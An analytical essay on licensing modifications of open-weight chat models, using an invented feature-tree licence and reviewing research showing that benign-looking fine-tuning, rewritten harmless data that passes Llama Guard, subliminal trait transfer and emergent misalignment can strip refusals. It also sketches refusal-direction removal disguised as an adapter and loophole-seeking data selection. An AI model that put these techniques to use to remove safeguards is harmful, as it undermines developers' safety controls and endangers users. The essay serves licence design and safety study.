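The rule exists because a licence that forbids sharing adaptations cannot also set terms for sharing them. A creator has two options on commercial use and three on adaptations (ND, SA or neither), which gives the six licences on offer.

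Creative Commons licences were originally built from four optional elements, which give sixteen combinations. An archived Wikipedia article, *Creative Commons license*, counts eleven of them as valid, since four contain both ND and SA and one contains no element. Creative Commons later made attribution mandatory because 98% of licensors asked for it, and retired the five licences without it, leaving six.

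Duan, Zhao and colleagues applied the pattern to AI models in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024). Their ModelGo licences have five options: attribution, non-commercial, no derivatives, responsible use and open source. Five independent options would give 32 licences, but they drafted nine. The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo License* page now offers eight.

In both families, each configuration is a licence, and that licence treats all modifications alike. If a novelist picks ND, people can't share a translation or a film version. The ModelGo equivalent stops people from sharing a quantised copy of a model as well as a copy with the refusals trained out. To treat those two copies differently, the developer would need a feature model in which each configuration is a derivative.

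Nobody appears to have proposed a model licence that lists the permitted modifications. The nearest work on language models is *Pimp My LLM* (2026), which applies variability modelling to the settings people choose when they run a model. These settings don't change the model's weights. On the legal side, *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019) presents a web tool that generates licence text for datasets from a set of options. The example that follows is therefore invented.

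### Thirty-six derivatives, of which twelve are allowed

Suppose the company that wants hospitals to adapt its chat model describes every derivative by four choices: how the licensee changed the weights, what data it trained on, whether it merged the model with another, and who can use the result. For data, the options are datasets from the company's list, the licensee's own data after a screening the company specifies, or none.

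```
Derivative
├── Method (mandatory), exactly one of:
│     ├── Quantisation only
│     ├── LoRA adapter
│     └── Full fine-tuning
├── Training data (optional), exactly one of:
│     ├── Listed datasets
│     └── Own screened data
├── Merging (optional)
└── Distribution (mandatory), exactly one of:
      ├── Internal
      └── Public

Rules:  Quantisation only, if and only if no Training data
        Full fine-tuning excludes Own screened data
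        Merging excludes Public
```

There are three methods, three options for data (none, listed, own), two for merging and two for distribution, so the tree alone allows 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 derivatives.

The first rule is there for consistency, because quantisation involves no training and the other two methods always do. The second reflects the company's guess that full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight, is too risky on data the company has never seen. The third keeps merged models in-house because the company cannot vouch for the other model in the merge. The first two rules concern only method and data, and the third only merging and distribution, so the permitted combinations for each pair can be counted separately and the two counts multiplied.

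| Stage | Pairs of method and data | Pairs of merging and distribution | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree alone | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| After the quantisation rule | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| After the own-data rule | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| After the merging rule | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The four remaining pairs of method and data are quantisation with no data, an adapter trained on listed datasets, an adapter trained on own data, and full fine-tuning on listed datasets. Each can be internal and unmerged, internal and merged, or public and unmerged. That makes twelve combinations, few enough that the company could print them all. *Type-Safe Feature-Oriented Product Lines* (2010) describes such a list as the simplest way to represent the legal combinations.

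Two details of the logic affect which derivatives the licence permits. If the first rule were only "quantisation excludes training data", the total would be 18, and the six extra derivatives would be fine-tuned models with no training data. No such model exists, but a licensee who had trained on a forbidden dataset might be tempted to describe its model that way. If a licensee could combine listed datasets with its own data, as the hospital might well want to, the total would be 15. The English phrase "either listed datasets or your own data" doesn't settle whether a licensee may use both, but the company has to decide that to draw the tree.

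### The same model as a clause

A lawyer could write the tree and its rules like this:

> **Permitted Derivatives**
>
> 1. You may make and use a Derivative only if this clause permits it.
> 2. You must make it by exactly one of these methods: (a) quantisation without training; (b) training a LoRA adapter; (c) full fine-tuning. You may also quantise a Derivative made by method (b) or (c).
> 3. For method (a), You must not use training data. For method (b), You must use either Listed Datasets or Your Own Screened Data, and not both. For method (c), You must use only Listed Datasets.
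> 4. You may merge a Derivative with another model if You keep the result Internal.
> 5. You may keep any other Derivative Internal or make it Public.
> 6. Paragraphs 2 to 5 apply to every change anyone made to the Model's weights to produce the Derivative, including changes made before You received it.
> 7. "Internal" means that only You and Your staff can use the Derivative, directly or through a website or programming interface. Any wider access makes it Public.

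The licence has to permit unmodified copies outside this clause, because every configuration includes a method and the unmodified model is therefore not a valid configuration. The definition of "Derivative" has to name adapters and quantised copies, since they might not count as derivatives under copyright law. "Training data" also needs a definition, because many quantisation programs run a few hundred sample texts through the model to determine how to round its weights, and the company presumably does not want to prohibit that.

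Paragraph 8 covers online services because older licences often don't. Most open-source conditions apply when somebody distributes a work, and running it as a service usually doesn't count as distribution. Duan and colleagues point out that companies mostly deploy models as services, so many of them never trigger the conditions.

Keeping distribution as a separate feature also avoids the common simplification of treating private and shared modifications alike. The European Commission's *Find and compare software licenses* tool sorts 53 licences by what users can, must and cannot do, and has a single box for "Modify/merge". It puts the NoDerivatives licence under "cannot modify", but Creative Commons lets people adapt an ND work if they don't share the result. This difference would matter a lot to a hospital that keeps a model on its own servers.

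### Three derivatives to test it on

The hospital trains a LoRA adapter on its own screened notes, quantises the result to 4 bits and runs it for its own staff. The clause permits this only because of the second sentence of paragraph 2, without which the hospital would appear to have used two methods. But that sentence also means that the adapter with and without quantisation count as one configuration in the feature model, so the company can't allow one and refuse the other until it adds a feature.

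A hobbyist quantises the release, merges it with a model that has no refusals and uploads the merged model. The clause forbids this, and a program could cite the rule that merging excludes public release. The program could also report that the same model would be valid if the hobbyist took it down and used it at home. The company might not like that result, because it had hoped to prevent merges with such models altogether, but its tree has only one yes-or-no feature for merging, which doesn't specify the other model. It would need at least two features under Merging, one for models it has approved and one for the rest.

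In the third case, volunteers train an adapter on a listed dataset for a language with few speakers. They add the adapter's numbers to the original weights and publish the sum, so that people can download one file instead of two. Practitioners routinely call this step "merging". One of the real models in Duan and colleagues' examples is named SmolLM-360M-Instruct_qlora_nf4_merged, which means that somebody trained an adapter on a 4-bit copy and then added it to the model's weights. If adding an adapter counts as merging, the volunteers have breached paragraph 4, but if merging requires two complete models, they are within paragraph 5.

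A solver correctly rejects the volunteers' model if Merging is set to true and correctly accepts it if Merging is set to false, so the company has to decide which setting applies by defining merging. A sensible definition would exclude adding an adapter to the model it was trained on. Creative Commons handles one of its own borderline cases in the same way, by stating in its licences that converting a work from one format to another is not an adaptation, whatever local copyright law says.

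### Choices the tree leaves open

The company could replace paragraph 7 with two prohibitions, one against fully fine-tuning the model on the licensee's own data and one against publishing merged models. Of the 36 derivatives in the tree, these prohibitions permit the same ones as the closed list, apart from the impossible combinations that the quantisation rule removes. The two approaches differ on everything outside the tree. For example, a licensee who trains an adapter on text scraped from the web that nobody has screened or listed breaks the closed list but neither prohibition.

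A more worrying example involves no training. People can find the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests and remove it from the weights. A developer who had thought only about fine-tuning would not have prohibited this. Paragraph 7 forbids it, but it also forbids every harmless method the company has not heard of.

Somebody therefore has to be able to add features. The company is the obvious choice because it knows the model and is held responsible for it, but it may lose interest in a two-year-old release. An outside body would stay involved longer but might be slow. Duan submitted two ModelGo licences to the Open Source Initiative in February 2025. According to Smith (2026), in *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0)*, the board had still not decided on them in late August 2026, partly because the drafts had changed so much. Eighteen months is a long time in this field,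 although approving a whole licence takes more work than adding one line to a list.

It might work to standardise the feature names and let each company choose its own rules. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) analysed the licences in more than 170,000 model repositories and recommends a similar approach to restrictions on use, with standard clauses that developers can customise with the help of software tools.

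Removing a feature is harder to justify than adding one. The hospital may have spent months on an adapter before the company deletes "own screened data" from the tree. But the company may be deleting it because it has found that the screening doesn't work. The fairest rule is probably to let an edit withdraw permission for future derivatives but not existing ones. The solver's comparison of two versions would show which edits this rule applies to.

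The comparison would miss a withdrawal if the company removed a dataset from its list but kept the tree, because the formula would stay the same. It would also miss a change to the files behind a dataset's web address. The list therefore needs a version number too, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset, which changes if anyone alters a single character.

Changing a definition can likewise change which models the licence restricts. Suppose the closed list applies only to derivatives, and the company's definition of a derivative includes distilled models. The company could exempt every distilled model from the list by removing them from the definition, without changing the feature model.

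The licence also has to cover derivatives of derivatives. Suppose it checked each person's changes separately. One firm could train an adapter on its own screened data and publish the result. A second firm could download that result, fully fine-tune it on a listed dataset and publish the new model. Each firm's changes would be permitted, but the final model would have been fully fine-tuned and also trained on the first firm's private data, a combination that the second rule forbids. Paragraph 6 therefore applies the rules to the model's whole history of changes.

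This creates a problem for merges. If two people start from the same release, one using an adapter and the other full fine-tuning, the merged model's history contains two methods, and paragraph 2 allows exactly one. Yet paragraph 4 lets either of them merge with an unrelated model, because that model wasn't made from the company's weights. Simple averaging works best between models with a common origin, so the restriction would affect many of the merges people want to make. The fix is to check each parent separately and then the result, which means running the formula three times on different descriptions.

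Later users also need to know the terms. The GPL and the Creative Commons licences grant rights directly to each new recipient, so people who pass the work on don't have to draft terms themselves. A licence with a closed list could do the same. The BigCode project, an open collaboration on models that write code, uses an OpenRAIL licence, so the restrictions on use also apply to every modified model. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares a modified model must also supply a model card at least as good as the original.

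Without a duty like that, terms get lost quickly. Duan and colleagues traced a small model back just a few steps to Llama 3.1, which had generated the conversations used to fine-tune it. By their reading, Llama's use restrictions apply to the conversations, but neither the dataset's card nor the model's mentions those restrictions.

So the licence has to specify which records a licensee keeps. For the invented release, these would be fingerprints of the starting weights and of every training file, the method and its settings, the output of the data screening, and the same record for each model the licensee merged. Anyone releasing a derivative publicly would include the record. Existing formats for listing the components of an AI system, such as SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, could hold some of this, but Duan and colleagues found that they have no built-in terms for actions such as fine-tuning and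 distillation. Hugging Face has fields for what a model was "trained on" or "merged from", which users fill in badly or not at all. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites should pass this information on automatically when somebody fine-tunes and re-releases a model, and that developers should sign their model cards cryptographically. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Nor can a record of what a firm did prove that it did nothing else.

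### Licences that programs can read

Computer scientists have long written licences in machine-readable form, mostly without feature models. The main language for this is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines a policy as a group of rules about an asset. Each rule is a permission to perform an action on the asset, a prohibition on doing so, or a duty to perform some action. A constraint limits a rule to certain conditions, such as dates or places, and a refinement narrows the action itself.

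Part of the invented licence might look like this in outline:

```
Policy from the company, about the Model

  Permission   action:      train an adapter
               constraint:  training data is own screened data
               duty:        keep a record of the training data

  Prohibition  action:      distribute publicly
               refinement:  a merged model
```

The core ODRL standard defines only two actions, use and transfer. Communities add others in what W3C calls a profile, and "train an adapter" would have to be added this way. DALICC, an Austrian project that helps people find and compare licences, had to make additions even for ordinary software terms. netidee's *For nerds* (2022), a blog post on the project, lists some of them, including a duty to give notice of modifications.

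Existing profiles for AI cover other questions. *AIUP*, by Golpayegani, Esteves and colleagues, expresses the intended and precluded uses of an AI system, to help its provider comply with the EU's AI Act. A very early W3C draft is meant to reconcile several competing vocabularies for AI, and defines terms such as data mining, which concerns what an AI developer may do with somebody else's content. The closest to a model licence is a student project outline, Trinity College Dublin's *Smart Responsible AI agreements for LLMs*, in which people who download a model accept an ODRL agreement that requires them to report how they use it. None of these has a vocabulary for merging or fine-tuning.

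ODRL would still be a reasonable base. According to *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026), the International Data Spaces Association, which writes rules for sharing data between companies, requires ODRL for all its usage policies, and the language is on its way to becoming an ISO standard. ODRL can also express dates, parties and duties, which a feature model's yes-or-no tree lacks. In *Composing complex licenses to facilitate contextual resources reuse*, Kieffer, Serrano-Alvarado and Bernelin describe a work that combines material under two licences. One allows distribution on television and streaming after 2030. The other allows television, streaming and film until 2050, but prohibits television until the end of 2040. Their program keeps every prohibition and duty from both licences but only the overlap of their permissions, which leaves streaming from 2031 to 2050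 and television from 2041 to 2050.

A feature model describes the whole derivative, whereas ODRL rules attach to actions. An ODRL policy might permit training an adapter on the licensee's own data and, separately, permit full fine-tuning on listed datasets. Somebody who does both to the same weights has performed two permitted actions, so the policy needs a further rule to exclude the combination. An author could write that rule, since an ODRL constraint may be a logical expression, but would have to think of it. A feature model already excludes the combination because the group under Method allows exactly one member, and a solver can show the author every combination the model still permits, including any unintended ones.

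A feature model also has only one interpretation. ODRL defines what a policy states, but leaves programmers to decide how a computer should apply it to a case. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) notes that two independent groups have supplied different methods for this. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) reports that the official account of ODRL's meaning was still a prose draft as of August 2025, and proposes a formal one. Its method would let a program compare a provider's policy with a request and find conflicts before any data is exchanged, much like the check the hospital wants to make before it starts training. Until people agree on one method, two programs could apply the same ODRL licence to the same case and get different results. That can't happen with a propositional formula, as long as both programs start from the same description of the derivative.

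XACML, an older standard for controlling access to computer systems, does specify how to reach a decision. A licence drafter has to choose between two defaults, which in XACML are called "deny unless permit" (a closed list of permitted modifications) and "permit unless deny" (a list of prohibitions).

The two approaches are easy to combine. The ODRL policy would hold the parties, dates and duties, plus one constraint requiring the derivative to be a valid configuration of version 1 of the feature model. The feature model would be a plain-text annex. It could use the Universal Variability Language, an existing format mentioned in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025).

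### Who gains from a list, and what it would have missed

The draft clause most helps someone about to spend money on a derivative. Under a clause like NVIDIA's old ban on weakening guardrails, the hospital could find out whether it had kept its licence only after training the model, and perhaps not even then. The draft clause lets it know before training, because every condition concerns something the hospital decides for itself: the method, the data, the merge and the audience. Once its lawyers have interpreted a few definitions, an engineer can check each new plan.

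A hosting site could run the same check whenever somebody uploads a model. The uploader would fill in a short form, and the site would either accept the derivative or name the rule it breaks. The check takes almost no effort, so the site could run it on every upload, whereas a person reading licences could cover only a few. Dishonest uploaders can lie on the form, so the check would mostly catch honest mistakes, but those seem to be common. Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer has good reason to want the licence to forbid, by default, methods the developer has never considered.

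A closed list would forbid methods that nobody had considered when it was written, and many useful methods start out that way. Researchers at Microsoft introduced LoRA in 2021. A list from 2020, however carefully drawn up, would have permitted quantisation and full fine-tuning but forbidden LoRA, which soon became one of the most popular and least expensive ways to adapt a model. The hospital follows its licence, so it would have had to wait for an amendment, while someone removing refusals would have ignored the licence and used LoRA the week it came out.

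The company can shorten the wait, for instance by promising to answer requests for new features within a month. It could also define features broadly enough to cover methods that don't exist yet. Duan and colleagues do something like this in their licence-checking software, which recognises nine kinds of action and defines them mostly by how much of the original ends up in the result. "Combine" means that the output contains the whole input, and "distil" means that it contains none of the input but performs similarly. Definitions like these should stay useful longer than the names of techniques. A 2020 list that permitted "a small set of extra weights, trained or otherwise produced, that leaves the original weights unchanged" would have covered LoRA, which appeared a year later.

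It would also have covered removing refusals without training. Deleting one direction from a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights is the same as adding the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 1 and the other 1 by 4,096. Anyone can save the two thin tables as a small separate file in the same format as a LoRA adapter and leave the original weights unchanged.

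## Can a modification that is on the list still produce an unsafe model?

A listed modification can produce an unsafe model even when it isn't combined with others. The invented licence treats "a LoRA adapter trained on listed datasets" as one option, but very different models can fit that description. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, using the same settings each time. One set produced a model with a harmful-response rate of 79.82%, and another produced a model with a rate of 4.73%. If the company had listed Dolly, a solver would accept both models.

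In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, citing that paper and several later ones, say that 100 harmless examples can be enough to do severe damage. The work from 2026 examines in more detail which examples weaken refusals and why.

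### Which examples do the damage

To find the risky examples, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made two reference versions of each model, one trained on harmful answers and one trained to prefer safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each version gives a direction of change, D for danger and S for safety. For every training example they then calculated ΔW, the change that a single training step on that example would make, and compared its direction with the other two:

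```
risk score = sum over the adapted weight tables of
             [ cos(ΔW, D) − cos(ΔW, S) ]
```

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. An example scores high if learning from it moves the model towards the harmful version, whatever the text is about. The researchers ranked the Dolly examples by score, divided them into five groups from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate adapter on each. The harmful-response rates, in that order, were 79.82%, 57.27%, 37.45%, 5.27% and 4.73%. They repeated this with three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, and the rates fell in the predicted order in ten of the twelve cases.

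Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *DataShield*. They compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the numbers it computes while processing text) before and after harmless fine-tuning. One direction in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another separates compliance from refusal. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests were as easy to tell apart as before, but the activations for harmful requests had moved a long way towards compliance. So the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more likely to answer requests in general.

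If that is right, the examples that most strongly train the model to comply should make it the least safe, and they do. The table gives harmful-response rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. Alpaca is another public instruction dataset.

| Training data for the adapter | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 11.00% | 11.00% |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random | 21.50% | 26.25% |
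| The 1,000 that push most towards compliance | 84.75% | 47.00% |
| The 1,000 that push least towards compliance | 3.25% | 0.75% |
| The 1,000 that a content classifier rates safest | 55.25% | 18.75% |
| 10,000 examples chosen at random | 80.50% | 61.75% |
| The same 10,000 without the riskiest fifth | 47.00% | 32.50% |

Every adapter in the table matches the same description in the invented licence, provided the company has listed both datasets. The draft clause doesn't require licensees to use a whole dataset, so someone who wanted a model with few refusals could pick the worst 1,000 examples from Dolly and still comply with the licence. Closing that loophole wouldn't solve the problem, because 10,000 examples chosen at random did almost as much damage.

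The row for the content classifier is relevant to the hospital, which wants to screen its own data and then train on it. An obvious screening tool is a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels text as safe or harmful. On Alpaca, training on the examples that Llama Guard rated safest did less damage than training on randomly chosen examples, but on Dolly it did more than twice as much damage as random selection. A classifier trained to detect harmful text won't necessarily detect harmless text that makes a model more compliant.

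### Harmless data that passes the screening

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, set out to build data of that kind. Training on harmful examples teaches a model to answer requests it would have refused, and the researchers reasoned that training on harmless requests could have the same effect if the model initially refused those too. They took instructions from Alpaca, rewrote each one so that the target model was more likely to refuse it, and kept the original harmless answer. Llama Guard flagged none of the resulting examples.

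Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of the rewritten instructions before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards. It also became more willing to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. On one standard set of harmful requests, an AI judge scored its answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. On ordinary instructions the model refused about as often as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so its everyday users would have noticed little change.

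In a smaller experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues inserted four alarming keywords into harmless instructions, either as a block at the end or scattered through the sentence. The model initially refused over 90% of the instructions in both versions. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training with the scattered keywords, but only 5% after training with the block. The researchers think that a model can learn to ignore a block in a predictable place, whereas scattered words force it to become less cautious in general. They ran each version only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference. A sensible feature tree would not include a branch for the position of keywords, even though it made this difference to safety.

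The hospital could produce this effect by accident. The original model might refuse to discuss some of what the hospital's notes describe, and training it to write those notes would teach it to answer instead. The experiments did not include medical data, so this is only a prediction from the proposed mechanism, but it suggests that the hospital's dataset might be one of the riskier ones, even though the hospital is the licence's most deserving user.

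### When the topic is a poor guide

The company might permit training data by topic, such as programming exercises. But Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that training on a narrow topic can have very broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they also found it in open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

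The control experiments make this difficult to address with a list. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and the earlier *Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on the insecure code did not either when the request gave a good reason for it, such as a computer security class. Two datasets could therefore contain the same flawed programs and differ only in the stated purpose of the request, and only one of them would produce the misaligned model. A list entry for "programming exercises" or "programs with security flaws" would cover both datasets.

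Later work has made the effect look more robust but has not settled its cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, tests eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It cites earlier studies that found the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible. A limit on adapter size would therefore not prevent the effect.

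There are three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned "persona" that the model already contains, the model may infer a bad intention from the data, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some support for a common mechanism. It compares models fine-tuned on different harmful topics and ranks their attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their connection to the misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether insecure-code examples change the model's weights in the same direction as training on the later harmful answers would. If researchers could measure such a link reliably, a developer could screen examples by their effect on the model instead of by their topic.

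### Traits that pass through numbers

In another set of experiments, the training data had no relevant topic. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 journal version, students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

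This happens mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, as all derivatives of an open-weight release do. Suppose a hobbyist makes a badly behaved derivative of the company's release, uses it to generate 10,000 arithmetic exercises, and publishes them. Another derivative trained on those exercises could pick up the bad behaviour, and nobody could find the problem by reading the exercises.

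Follow-up studies have mostly widened the finding:

- Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can pass through the scores that a judge model gives to a student's answers, even if the judge writes none of the training text. They detected no transfer from judges built on a different model.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait can miss the change.
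- *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text, and cites evidence that capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can also transfer.

A licence could add a feature for data or scores that another derivative of the same release produced, and forbid it. This rule would be useful because transfer is most consistent between derivatives of the same release. It would not cover every case, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work reporting that transfer can also occur between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. The rule would also depend on people knowing where their data came from.

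Many of the traits in the original experiments were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and the researchers consider this a limitation, according to Nature Asia. It's unclear how often ordinary synthetic data carries more serious traits. However, hidden traits leave traces in the finished model that don't appear in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recovers the trait by comparing a model's activations before and after training, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies it from the LoRA adapter alone.

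### What published derivatives look like

Most of these experiments use data chosen or built to have an effect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that the public had already uploaded to Hugging Face. Eleven of them were derivatives of two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and averages results across five sets of harmful requests and attacks. The table shows the difference between each derivative's score and that of its original chat model.

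| Derivative | Base | Purpose, from its model card | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14.16 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | Competitive programming | −13.45 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | Function calling | −5.65 |
| code-instruct | Llama | Writing code | −3.05 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | Following instructions, trained on harmful data | −2.66 |
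| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | Assessing cyber threats | −1.98 |
| Abliterated | Llama | Removing refusals | −1.92 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | Function calling | −1.09 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | Checking content against rules | +0.46 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | Function calling | +18.47 |

The descriptions predict the results poorly. The model trained on a content-safety dataset lost the most points, and a model trained on harmful data lost fewer than a model for programming contests. The two Llama models for function calling (using external software tools) are both full fine-tunes on variants of the same kind of synthetic data, but one lost about five times as many points as the other. The Qwen model for function calling gained 18.47 points but scored 29.65 points worse at answering harmless requests, so it had largely become more reluctant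 to answer anything.

Small differences in this table may mean nothing, because the three AI judges that labelled the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. The score also fell by only 1.92 points for a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed, so either the score is insensitive or the removal worked badly. But the gap between a 14-point loss and a 6-point gain among derivatives of the same Llama model is probably too large to be noise.

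Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't estimate the risk of a typical upload. Their average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group also includes the raw Llama-3.2-1B, which never had the chat model's safety training. On average, the seven actual Llama derivatives lost 3.1 points and the four Qwen derivatives gained 0.7.

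### Would a limit on training help?

If a list can't describe the data well enough, it could instead limit how much training people do. "At most 1,000 examples" is easy to write into a licence and to check against a training record.

Some of the evidence supports limiting the amount of fine-tuning. In the DataShield experiments, 1,000 random examples from Dolly raised the harmful-response rate from 11.00% to 21.50%, while 10,000 raised it to 80.50%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 examples from Alpaca, and the larger sets moved the weights further in the danger direction and did more damage. In one run that they followed step by step, the weights at first moved quickly in the danger direction, while the safety score (from a separate model that rates answers) fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score collapsed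 to below 1. A limit that stopped training before the collapse would have prevented most of the harm, though not every model showed this pattern on every dataset.

But a limit of 1,000 examples would have allowed both the model at 3.25% and the one at 84.75%. The worst 1,000 examples from Dolly did more damage than 10,000 random ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues used only 100 rewritten examples to raise the average harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.01 to 2.03. So a limit on the number of examples lowers the risk from a typical dataset but does little about a bad one.

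Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how training length affects a different safeguard, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags harmful requests. Its operator sets a threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the old threshold may no longer give that rate. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps without changing the probe. The damage to the safeguard was greatest at 25 steps for all three datasets, although they had predicted that it would never shrink as training went on.

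The choice of data mattered far more than the number of steps. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the model's worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. With Alpaca, it was 1.6 times the target after 25 steps and 1.4 times after 100. These results measure false alarms, not harmful answers, and come from one training run per dataset on a model without safety training, so they are weak evidence about refusals. But they show that the shortest training isn't the safest for every safeguard, and that fine-tuning can disrupt a safeguard outside the weights.

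A limit on steps also doesn't restrict the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B at a tenth of the learning rate they had used for adapters, the riskiest group of examples produced a harmful-response rate of 10.73%, compared with 41% to 71% for the riskiest groups with adapters. Both the method and the learning rate changed, so this doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safer, but it does undermine the invented company's guess that full fine-tuning is the method to worry about.

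### How much of the risk can a developer remove?

A defender of the list could argue, with some support, that most fine-tuning does little harm. Eight of the eleven derivatives in the audit either gained on safety or lost about three points or fewer. In *Safety Offset Learning*, models trained on ordinary Alpaca data stayed close to their original level of safety. The DataShield results for Alpaca look worse, but part of the difference comes from the choice of test. The adapters trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples more than doubled the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4, but on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 7.93% to 5.17%.

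Larger models may also be more robust. Most of the experiments on refusals used models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion, where the riskiest examples produced rates of 55.09% and 28.91%. The larger model did better but was still far from safe. In the audit, however, four derivatives of an 8-billion model gained an average of 1.4 points on safety, while four derivatives of a 27-billion model lost an average of 2.3. None of this evidence covers open-weight models with hundreds of billions of weights.

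Filtering the data also helps. Removing the 20% of examples that pushed the model most towards compliance cut the harmful-response rate on Dolly from 80.50% to 47.00%, still more than four times the original rate. It worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, where the rate fell from 23.75% to 14.25%, close to the original 12.75%. Other methods change the training, for example by freezing the weights that matter most for safety or by adding a safety constraint.

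Han and Takahashi repair models after they have been modified. They extract a direction from the original chat model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and turn it into a small adapter that anyone can add to a derivative without further training. The adapter raised the average safety score of the Llama group from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. It also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and three of the eight did worse overall. A licence could make such an adapter a mandatory feature, but the company would have to publish it, and people could reverse its sign to weaken refusals.

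The company could also make its descriptions much narrower. It could list one file of 1,000 low-risk examples, identified by its fingerprint, instead of Dolly, and fix the learning rate and number of steps. If the company trained and tested an adapter from that recipe itself, it would have good reason to expect a licensee's adapter to behave similarly. The volunteers working on a language with few speakers could use such a recipe if the company prepared one for their dataset, but the hospital could not, because the company has never seen its notes.

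## Do the risks of separate modifications add up?

The company could test each modification on its list separately, but licensees will combine them, and ten optional modifications make 1,024 combinations, too many to test. If the risks added up, eleven tests would be enough: one of the released model and one of each modification. In most experiments, they don't add up. Harmless fine-tunes carried out one after another usually do less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and how much less depends on their order. A few combinations of modifications do far more damage than the sum.

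### The additive forecast

The released model has a harmful-response rate of r0. Suppose one modification alone changes this rate by a and another alone changes it by b, both in percentage points.

```
additive forecast for both  =  r0 + a + b
interaction                 =  measured rate for both − additive forecast
```

The two modifications are additive if the interaction is zero. If the interaction is positive, the combination is more harmful than forecast, and if it is negative, the combination is less harmful.

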